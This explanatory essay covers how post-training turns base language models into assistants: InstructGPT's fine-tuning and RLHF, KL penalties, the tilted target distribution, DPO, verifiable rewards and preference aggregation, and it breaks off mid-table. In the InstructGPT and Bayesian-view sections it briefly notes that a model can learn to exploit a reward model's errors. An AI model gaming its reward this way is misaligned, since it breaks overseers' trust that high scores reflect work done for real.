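# Post-training as a shift from the distribution of internet text to the distribution of helpful responses

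## Why does a model trained on internet text not simply answer the question?

Large language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Developers gather a very large corpus, much of it from the internet, and train the model to give high probability to the text that comes next. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, which takes instructions and responds to them. In a common account, the base model approximates the distribution of internet text, and post-training moves it towards the distribution of helpful responses.

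OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a January 2022 post, compares how two models responded to a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model, wrote four more requests of the same kind, to explain the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang theory and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 by post-training, answered in one sentence that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

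GPT-3's output is useless as an answer but rather good as a prediction of the text that would come next. A bare request to explain something to a small child probably appears on the web most often in a list, such as a worksheet, a set of writing exercises, or a page of ideas for teachers, and one list item is most likely to be followed by another. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), describing GPT-3 as guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

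The paper that accompanied the post, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contains similar samples. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French. Given a question about the purpose of a list in some code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. GPT-3 did sometimes answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. OpenAI picked these samples by hand, so they illustrate a kind of failure but don't show how often it occurred.

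### Predicting the next token

In mathematical terms a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts a text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

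P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the procedure.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to lower its average cross-entropy loss over the corpus. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. To do well on new text, the model has to treat similar contexts alike, because a model that only stored the corpus would give every new sentence a probability of zero. This is why the model can continue a request about the moon landing that no webpage contains word for word.

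The loss has no term for truth or for what a reader wants. As Aboulalaâ puts it, a high probability means "typical, not correct".

### Two ways to miss a target

Cross-entropy training has an equivalent description, which the rest of the subject depends on. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

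KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy equals KL(corpus‖model) plus the entropy of the corpus, which training cannot change. Lowering cross-entropy therefore lowers KL(corpus‖model), so pretraining brings the model's distribution closer to that of the corpus.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. Suppose only an explanation or a further request can follow the moon-landing prompt. The table gives the divergence, using natural logarithms, for two ways a model might get the proportions wrong.

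| Corpus | Model | KL(corpus‖model) | KL(model‖corpus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% explanations, 50% requests | 1% explanations, 99% requests | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1% explanations, 99% requests | 50% explanations, 50% requests | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the top row, the model has nearly dropped something that the corpus contains, so KL(corpus‖model), called the forward direction, is larger. If the model's share of explanations fell to zero, the forward KL would become infinite, while KL(model‖corpus), the reverse direction, would stay below 0.7. In the bottom row, the model often produces something that the corpus hardly contains, so the reverse KL is larger. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) describes the same contrast for a small model that learns from a larger one: the forward direction penalises failing to put probability where the target has some, and the reverse penalises putting probability where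 the target has none.

Both directions of the divergence reach zero only when the model matches its target perfectly. According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), they favour different solutions when the model is not flexible enough to match its target. No real model matches the web exactly, so the choice of direction matters. Pretraining uses the forward direction, which pushes a base model to cover every regular kind of text in its corpus, including exercise sheets, and penalises it less for producing text that the corpus would not contain. Aboulalaâ connects this weaker penalty with hallucination, in which a model produces fluent statements that are made up.

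### A mixture of authors

The corpus has no single author, which helps to explain why a base model seems to behave so differently from one prompt to the next. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the distribution of human text as a mixture:

p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here c is the context, or the text so far, and u is what comes next. The writer's state, z, includes their beliefs, mood and goals, which the corpus does not record. The term p(z|c) is the probability that the writer is in state z, given the context, and p(u|c,z) is the probability that this writer would continue with u. The integral adds up the products of these terms over all possible writers. The result, p(u|c), is an average of what many people might write next, weighted by how likely each writer is.

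In an invented example, there are only two possible writers, one compiling a list of exercises and the other explaining things to children. Given the bare moon-landing prompt, the compiler has probability 0.8 and the explainer 0.2. The compiler continues with another request 95% of the time and the explainer 5% of the time, so the probability of another request is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If putting a few questions with good answers before the prompt reverses the weights, that probability drops to 0.23. The added text changes only p(z|c), the weights on the two writers. It doesn't change how either writer continues or teach the model anything new about the moon.

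Few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before a request, was the usual way to get answers out of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports in a footnote that two OpenAI researchers competed to find the prefix that best put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. Each spent an hour searching, and the winning prefix became a baseline in the paper's experiments.

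The formula describes human text. Kang and colleagues further claim that a trained model follows it, assuming the idealised conditions of a representative corpus and training that has converged. An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), proposed the related hypothesis that a model infers from the context what kind of author is writing, represents this internally and continues the text accordingly.

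*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer base models from several developers on 500 mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output was in the form of an answer or just continued the text. Each model received the questions on their own, and then inside a template, fixed text that presented them as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant who solves problems. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the right template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered the smallest share of questions without a template, and the paper called it "a nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template.

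### InstructGPT

A prefix has to be included with every prompt. OpenAI's alternative was to change the model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in the paper that introduced InstructGPT, attributed the problem to the training objective. They called the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a webpage is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They added that making a model larger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. On this view, a larger GPT-3 would predict webpages better but would still tend to extend a list.

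The first of their three steps was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote example responses to prompts that they had made up or that users of OpenAI's models had submitted. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts paired with such responses. SFT still uses the next-token prediction loss, so the mathematics of the previous paragraphs still applies, with a small, purpose-made corpus in place of the web.

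The researchers next trained a reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to score responses. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and each pair in a ranking served as a preference comparison, a judgement that one response is better than the other. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance.

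The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. For each of 31,000 prompts, the model generated a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model towards higher scores. A penalty based on KL divergence kept the model close to the SFT model it started from, because optimising too far for the score produces responses that the reward model overrates. Later papers call a model in the SFT model's role here the reference model. Training against a reward model built from human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

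Labellers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 ± 3% of the time. When GPT-3 was given the few-shot prefix, they preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. An even split would be 50%, so an hour's search for a good prefix closed 14 points of GPT-3's 35-point gap, and closing the other 21 required a change to the model. Labellers even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

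The labellers who judged the outputs had also supplied training data, which could have biased their judgments. Labellers who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts could also have introduced bias, because most came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, but the results changed little on prompts that users had written for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 they had trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to both by a wide margin. About 57% of user prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while academic collections lean towards tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification. Training on instructions was evidently not enough unless they included the sort that people actually give.

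In tasks where the response should draw only on the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The table in OpenAI's post, which averages over model sizes, gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for the model trained with SFT alone. Reinforcement learning therefore reversed part of the improvement from SFT, although labellers still preferred the results.

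RLHF made the model worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To reduce these losses, the researchers mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, so the model kept training to predict web text while it learned to score well on the reward model. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty and removed much of the loss, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests. The name InstructGPT properly refers to this mixed version, whose training only partly replaced the old objective of predicting web text.

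SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest model together used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit by prompting.

These results concern models from 2020 and 2022, which were far weaker than current assistants, so the percentages may not apply to post-training today. Developers have also rearranged the procedure since then. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the system that Liu and colleagues set out to understand, went from base model to reinforcement learning with no SFT.

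### The framing and what it assumes

The argument is that pretraining fits a model to P(internet text), and post-training refits it to P(helpful response | instruction). This argument depends on three assumptions.

One assumption behind describing post-training as a shift from internet text is that the base model is a model of internet text. This was a fair description of GPT-3. It is doubtful for the Qwen2.5 models that answered every bare question because, as *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) notes, their pretraining data already included questions and answers written by chat models.

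The framing also assumes that P(helpful response | instruction) exists and can be specified. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations, rankings and a penalty, and never specified such a distribution. They stated that the outcome reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not a broader notion of human values. The labellers agreed with one another in roughly 73% of comparisons.

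Finally, the formula takes a single response as its unit. This exactly matches InstructGPT's training, in which the model produced one response to a prompt, the reward model scored it and the episode ended. The formula does not obviously fit an assistant that holds a long conversation, or one that works for hours through a series of actions whose results change what it should do next.

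## What distribution does each post-training method aim at?

Ouyang and colleagues never wrote down a distribution of helpful responses, but every training objective implies a target distribution, which is the one a model would have if it satisfied the objective perfectly. Developers use several post-training methods with different targets, so P(helpful response | instruction) stands for several distributions. Below, x is a prompt, y is a response, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives y in response to x, and π0(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model.

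### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT aims at the distribution of the demonstrators' responses. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split its loss into two parts, just as the cross-entropy loss splits in pretraining:

SFT loss = KL(demonstrators‖π) + entropy of the demonstrators' responses

Both terms are averages over the prompts in the dataset, and training can lower only the first, which is a forward KL. If seven in ten demonstrators answered the moon-landing prompt in one sentence and three in ten wrote a paragraph, a model that minimised the objective would answer in one sentence 70% of the time and write a paragraph 30% of the time. If the dataset has only one demonstration for a prompt, the literal target is that exact text every time. The target does not determine how the model responds to prompts outside the dataset, which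 depends on how the model generalises.

The target includes the demonstrators' mistakes along with their good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why imitating people may not be enough. A model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The example is about human text in general, but it would also apply to demonstrators who shared the misconception.

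### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF replaces the demonstrators' distribution with one built from judgements. The usual assumption is the one behind InstructGPT's reward model, that differences in score are log odds. It is called the Bradley–Terry model. In symbols, a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where r(x,y) is the reward of a response. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Whether real preferences have this form is a matter for the next section. For each comparison, the loss of the reward model is

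−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

where y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any predicted preference, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift also leaves the optimum of the next stage unchanged.

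### The tilted distribution

In that stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the model to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference model, with weight β. Finding the optimum takes only a few lines of algebra. For a single prompt, which the notation can then leave out, both terms are sums over all possible responses:

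J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π0(y)]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1 and so do not form a probability distribution. Let Z be their sum. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

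Replacing the denominator inside the logarithm with Z π*(y) then gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the model being trained. Training can therefore raise J only by lowering KL(π‖π*), which reaches zero when π equals π*. The tilted distribution π* is the reference model's distribution with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves it with y replaced by a trajectory, the whole record of a model's attempt at a task.

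The objective involves both KL(π‖π0), which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and KL(π‖π*), which measures how far it is from its target. The second is a reverse KL, so it penalises the model more for producing responses that are unlikely under the target than for missing likely ones, whereas SFT minimises a forward KL, which does the opposite. InstructGPT's full objective also included updates on web text, so its target was a compromise between the tilted distribution and the distribution of web text.

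### Four responses

Suppose a reference model can give only four responses to the moon-landing prompt, with the invented probabilities and rewards below. At β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.72, 20.1 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.68, 2.01 and 1.00, which add up to Z = 4.29. Dividing each product by Z gives the target distribution.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
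|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another request | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Stiff explanation | 0.25 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Clear explanation | 0.10 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Short story | 0.05 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The average reward is 0.70 under the reference model, 2.26 under the target at β = 1 and 2.91 under the target at β = 0.5. A smaller β gives the reward more weight, so the target moves further from the reference model.

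Z cancels out of the ratio between any two responses:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π0(y₁) / π0(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β]

The reference model is six times as likely to write another request as to give the clear explanation. The clear explanation's reward is higher by 3, and exp(3) is about 20, so at β = 1 the target makes the clear explanation about 3.3 times as likely as another request. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a labeller prefers the clear explanation are also about 20 to 1. The target's odds at β = 1 are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the labellers' odds. Halving β squares the labellers' odds in this product.

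The clear explanation and the story have the same reward, so they keep their 2 to 1 ratio at every β. The labellers prefer neither, and the ratio still reflects how common each was before reinforcement learning. If the reference model comes almost directly from pretraining, that ratio comes from web text. RLHF in this form reweights the distribution it starts from rather than replacing it, and responses with equal rewards keep their old proportions.

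The penalty also discourages the model from giving the single best answer every time. A model that always gave the clear explanation would have an average reward of 3 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.10), or 2.30, so its J would be 0.70. The reference model also has a J of 0.70, because its average reward is 0.70 and it has no penalty. The tilted distribution has a higher J, 1.46.

The exponential form depends on the choice of penalty. Huang and colleagues derive the optimum for a forward penalty, which is KL(π0‖π) if the starting point is the reference model. This optimum multiplies each starting probability by β/(λ − r(y)), with λ chosen so that the new probabilities sum to 1. For the four responses at β = 1, this gives about 0.19, 0.11, 0.47 and 0.23. The best two hardly change, but the extra request, which has the lowest reward, is now more likely than the stiff explanation.

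### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims at the same tilted distribution without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for π* and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of π* turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

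−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π0(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π0(y_l|x)])

We can check this with the four responses at β = 1. The probability of the clear explanation rises from 0.10 to 0.47, a log ratio of about 1.54, and the probability of the extra request falls from 0.60 to 0.14, a log ratio of about −1.46. The log ratios differ by 3, which is also the difference between the two responses' rewards.

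Each DPO update raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The update is larger the more the model's implicit rewards favor the wrong response. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it does not need to generate text during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

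The equivalence holds at the optimum and requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons to determine the rewards, and a language model flexible enough to represent the optimal distribution.

### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, an automatic check, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known one, can supply the reward. Suppose a check on the four responses gives 1 to the clear explanation and the story and 0 to the others. The model passes 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty raises this pass rate, and at first seems to have no target distribution.

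Huang and colleagues identify one. It is the model's current distribution restricted to the responses that pass:

π⁺(y|x) = r(x,y) π(y|x) / ρ(x)

where ρ(x) is the pass rate. In the example, π⁺ gives the clear explanation a probability of 0.67 and the story 0.33. The forward divergence KL(π⁺‖π) equals −log ρ(x), here 1.90, so reducing the divergence is the same as raising the logarithm of the pass rate. A recent method called MaxRL does exactly this. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the pass rate itself, which Huang and colleagues show is a first-order approximation. The two methods differ in how they weight prompts: relative to ordinary reinforcement learning, MaxRL gives a prompt that the model passes 15% of the time six times the weight of one that it passes 90% of the time.

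The formula for π⁺ contains π, so the target can move as the model changes. An ideal update does not move it, because the probability of every passing response grows by the same factor and the 2 to 1 ratio stays the same. But real training uses a limited number of samples. If a batch happens to contain the clear explanation four times and the story once, the update may push their ratio to 3 to 1, which then becomes the ratio in the new target. The tilted distribution depends on a fixed reference model, so its ratio stays at 2 to 1 whatever the last batch contained. Huang and colleagues argue that such sampling errors accumulate and reduce variety over long training, as a later section discusses. Their main analysis covers only rewards of 0 and 1 and describes behaviour on the training prompts, not generalisation to new ones.

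### The targets compared

The first six rows below follow Huang and colleagues' table of targets. That table omits RLHF with a KL penalty and DPO, so the last two rows come from the derivations above.

| Method | Target distribution | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The corpus | Forward KL |
| SFT | The demonstrators' responses | Forward KL |
| Distillation with SFT | A teacher model's responses | Forward KL |
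| On-policy distillation | A teacher model's responses | Reverse KL |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The current model's own correct responses | Forward KL, to first order |
| MaxRL | The current model's own correct responses | Forward KL |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | The reference model tilted by the reward | Reverse KL |
| DPO | The reference model tilted by an implicit reward | Forward KL, over comparisons |

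The entry for DPO follows *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which describes DPO as fitting a classifier to preference data. DPO brings the model's implied probability of each preference, not its probability of each response, closer to the data.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the SFT version, the student learns from text that the teacher generated. In the on-policy version, the student generates the text, and the teacher's probabilities for that text guide the update. Both versions aim at the teacher's distribution, but Huang and colleagues show that their updates differ in how noisy they are. The random error in the on-policy updates vanishes when the student already matches the teacher, while SFT updates remain noisy. But on-policy updates can become far noisier than SFT updates when the student often generates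 text to which the teacher assigns very low probability.

Developers now often combine these methods. According to Huang and colleagues, developers commonly train expert models for separate domains with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and distil them into a single model, for instance by on-policy distillation. The final model's immediate training target is then the behaviour of the expert models.

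### Reward as evidence

The formula for the tilted distribution has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. On this reading, RLHF updates a belief about what text to write, given that the text should be good.

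Their derivation treats exp(r(y)) as the probability that a response is acceptable, so rewards must be zero or less. Subtracting 3 from all four rewards in the example meets this requirement without changing the target. The probabilities of acceptance are then 0.05, 0.14, 1 and 1. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep each with its probability of acceptance, we keep about 21% of them. The four responses appear among those kept in the proportions 0.14, 0.16, 0.47 and 0.23, which is the tilted distribution at β = 1.

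This procedure, called rejection sampling, produces the target distribution without training, but it discards nearly four in five responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead fits a model to the posterior by reducing a divergence, which statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates two decisions that can go wrong independently: what the target should be and how to approximate it.

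*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the approximation failing. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one line of film dialogue. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing the line, made no progress for some 40 training steps and then learned to produce it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned. A tilted distribution can give a high probability to a rare response if the reward is large enough, but training only reinforces responses that the model generates. Clay and colleagues report that giving partial credit for near misses can overcome this problem.

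### What happens without the penalty

Korbak and colleagues also argue that maximising reward without the penalty must lead to what they call distribution collapse. The objective is then E[r(y)], and putting any probability on a response with less than the maximum reward lowers it. If there is one best response, the optimal policy gives that response every time.

Better exploration would not help, because the optimum is the same even if training samples every possible text equally often. A perfect reward would not help either, because a model that could write only one poem would be a poor language model, even if that poem were truly the best answer to a request for a poem. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where people may want only the best output, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most likely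 output is often of poor quality.

When several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective allows collapse onto one of them but doesn't require it. In the four-response example, any split of probability between the clear explanation and the story earns the maximum of 3, as long as the other two responses get none. Exact ties are probably rare when a reward model assigns a fine-grained score, but they are normal with a pass-or-fail check, where all correct answers get the same reward.

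*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the objective itself. According to the paper, a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning. The paper instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. For the four responses, these would be 0, 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43. The clear explanation and the story would become equally likely, and the reference model would no longer affect the choice between them.

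### Is it reinforcement learning at all?

One can still write the penalised objective as the maximisation of a reward. The definition of KL divergence gives a new reward for each response:

r′(y) = r(y) + β[log π0(y) − log π(y)]

Unlike an ordinary reward, r′(y) depends on the model being trained and falls as the model becomes more likely to give the response. At the tilted distribution, it is the same for every response (1.46 for each of the four in the example at β = 1), so shifting probability from one response to another would bring no gain. Korbak and colleagues consider this description correct but unhelpful, because reinforcement learning gives no reason to choose such a reward.

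They support this with a "double dissociation" argument, which shows that each of two things can occur without the other. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation makes models degenerate, so their text becomes less fluent and less varied, as earlier researchers had found in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. Minimising divergence, however, works well even without reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence.

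Their example of divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning is generative distributional control, which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). The user first specifies constraints, and the explicit target is the distribution that meets them with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Training then reduces the forward KL from this target to the model.

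Some constraints, such as a ban on curses, apply to each response separately. Let b(y) be 1 if response y contains no curse and 0 if it does. The target is then π0(y) b(y) / Z, which removes every response with a curse and leaves the rest in their original proportions.

Other constraints apply to the whole distribution. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give the example of requiring that half of a model's texts mention women. They say that reward maximisation cannot express this constraint, because it scores one text at a time and the proportion can only be measured across many texts.

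With a KL penalty, however, a suitable reward can produce the balance. Suppose 30% of the reference model's texts mention women. At β = 1, a reward of 0.85 for each text that does so gives a target of 50%. If the reference model started at 40%, the same reward would give 61%, so the user has to know the starting percentage to choose the reward. More generally, the reward r(y) = β log[p(y)/π0(y)] makes any chosen distribution p the tilted target, as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything p includes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this kind.

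*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) argues that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general. Distribution matching is more general mainly because it lets practitioners state a target directly and choose the divergence, not because it can reach more distributions.

Both halves of the double dissociation rest on evidence from 2022 or earlier, and later evidence has made the first half less clear. Huang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model was more accurate on problems similar to those in training, but its accuracy collapsed on a harder set. Reinforcement learning without the penalty can therefore bring real gains in accuracy, at least on problems like those in training.

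Korbak and colleagues acknowledged three limits of their Bayesian view. It took the reward model as given, although a reward model is only a proxy for what people want and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. It did not yet explain an earlier team's finding that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. It also offered little guidance on practical choices such as the value of β.

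### The case for reinforcement learning

DPO, the simpler method, should do just as well as RLHF if both have the same target. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning gives the same result as DPO, however few comparisons there are, under certain assumptions. They assume that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the language model can represent that optimum. They also note that a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons that trained it, and that generating text from the language model adds none.

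In practice, the two-stage methods usually perform better. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained the openly available Pythia language models to summarise posts. They compared ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of human comparisons, with an online version in which the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt. A reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked these summaries, and the best and worst became a new comparison for DPO. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction.

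The penalty for diverging from the reference model could not explain the gap, because it was the same in both versions. If the extra text helped simply by making optimisation easier, adding more should have helped further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Learning a simple reward model takes fewer comparisons than learning to write good summaries. Reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all language models. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one that matched it in size, which supports this explanation.

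If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with summaries of only two words, where the online version gained at most about one percentage point. They also tested a reward based on word overlap with a reference summary, where knowing how to grade means knowing the answer, and the online version gained nothing. Both results fit the prediction, but they come from one kind of task and fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to refute the explanation.

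This is consistent with the mathematics of the tilted distribution, and Swamy and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning stage as a reverse KL projection onto the models that training can reach. But it weakens the conclusion that Korbak and colleagues drew from the double dissociation. The two versions of DPO used the same human judgements and had the same ideal target, yet produced models of different quality, so minimising a divergence cannot be the whole reason RLHF works. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, where writing a good solution is much harder than recognising one.

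## Do human preferences define a distribution of helpful responses?

A preference comparison records which of two responses a rater thinks is better, but not how often a model should give each one. RLHF gets from these judgements to probabilities in two steps. The comparisons determine a reward, then the reward, the reference model and β together determine the tilted distribution. Both steps can lose or distort what the raters expressed.

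### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The first step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The model assumes that each response has a single score, the same for every rater. It also implies that odds multiply, so if raters prefer A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

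The model also treats the rate of disagreement as a measure of strength of preference. When 73% of judgements favour A, it places A one unit above B, whether 73% of raters are sure of A and the rest are sure of B, or every rater slightly prefers A and picks it 73% of the time.

### A cycle

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each person's preferences are consistent but the group's are not. In an equivalent version, a third of raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

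No scores can produce this pattern. If they could, multiplying the three odds of 2 to 1 around the cycle would mean that A is preferred to itself at 8 to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the exclusion of such cycles a decisive disadvantage of deriving preferences from scores. Psychologists have long disputed whether one person's preferences can form a cycle, but the example does not depend on the answer.

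Training will still find the scores that fit best, and Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted model gets each response's average win rate right even when it gets individual pairs wrong. In the cycle, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three average one half and receive equal rewards. The fitted model predicts an even split for every pair, as it would for raters who had no preferences. Since responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, the tilted distribution is the same as the reference model's at every β, and more comparisons would not change this.

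The result also depends on how often raters compared each pair. Suppose that they compared A with each of the others twice as often as they compared B with C. The best-fitting rewards then put C 0.17 above A and B 0.17 below A, even though the raters' preferences are unchanged. With a reference model that gives all three equal probability and β = 0.1, the target would give C a probability of 82%. Munos and colleagues prove that, in general, if the Bradley–Terry model does not fit the preferences perfectly, the rewards depend on how often each response appeared in the comparisons.

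### A majority of 60%

The second step also has problems, even when the rewards are exactly right. Suppose only A and B are possible and 60% of raters prefer A. The odds in favor of A are 1.5 to 1, so A's reward is higher than B's by log 1.5, or 0.41. The target multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). The table gives A's share of the target.

| β | Reference model gives A 50% | Reference model gives A 10% | Reference model gives A 1% |
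|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 2% |
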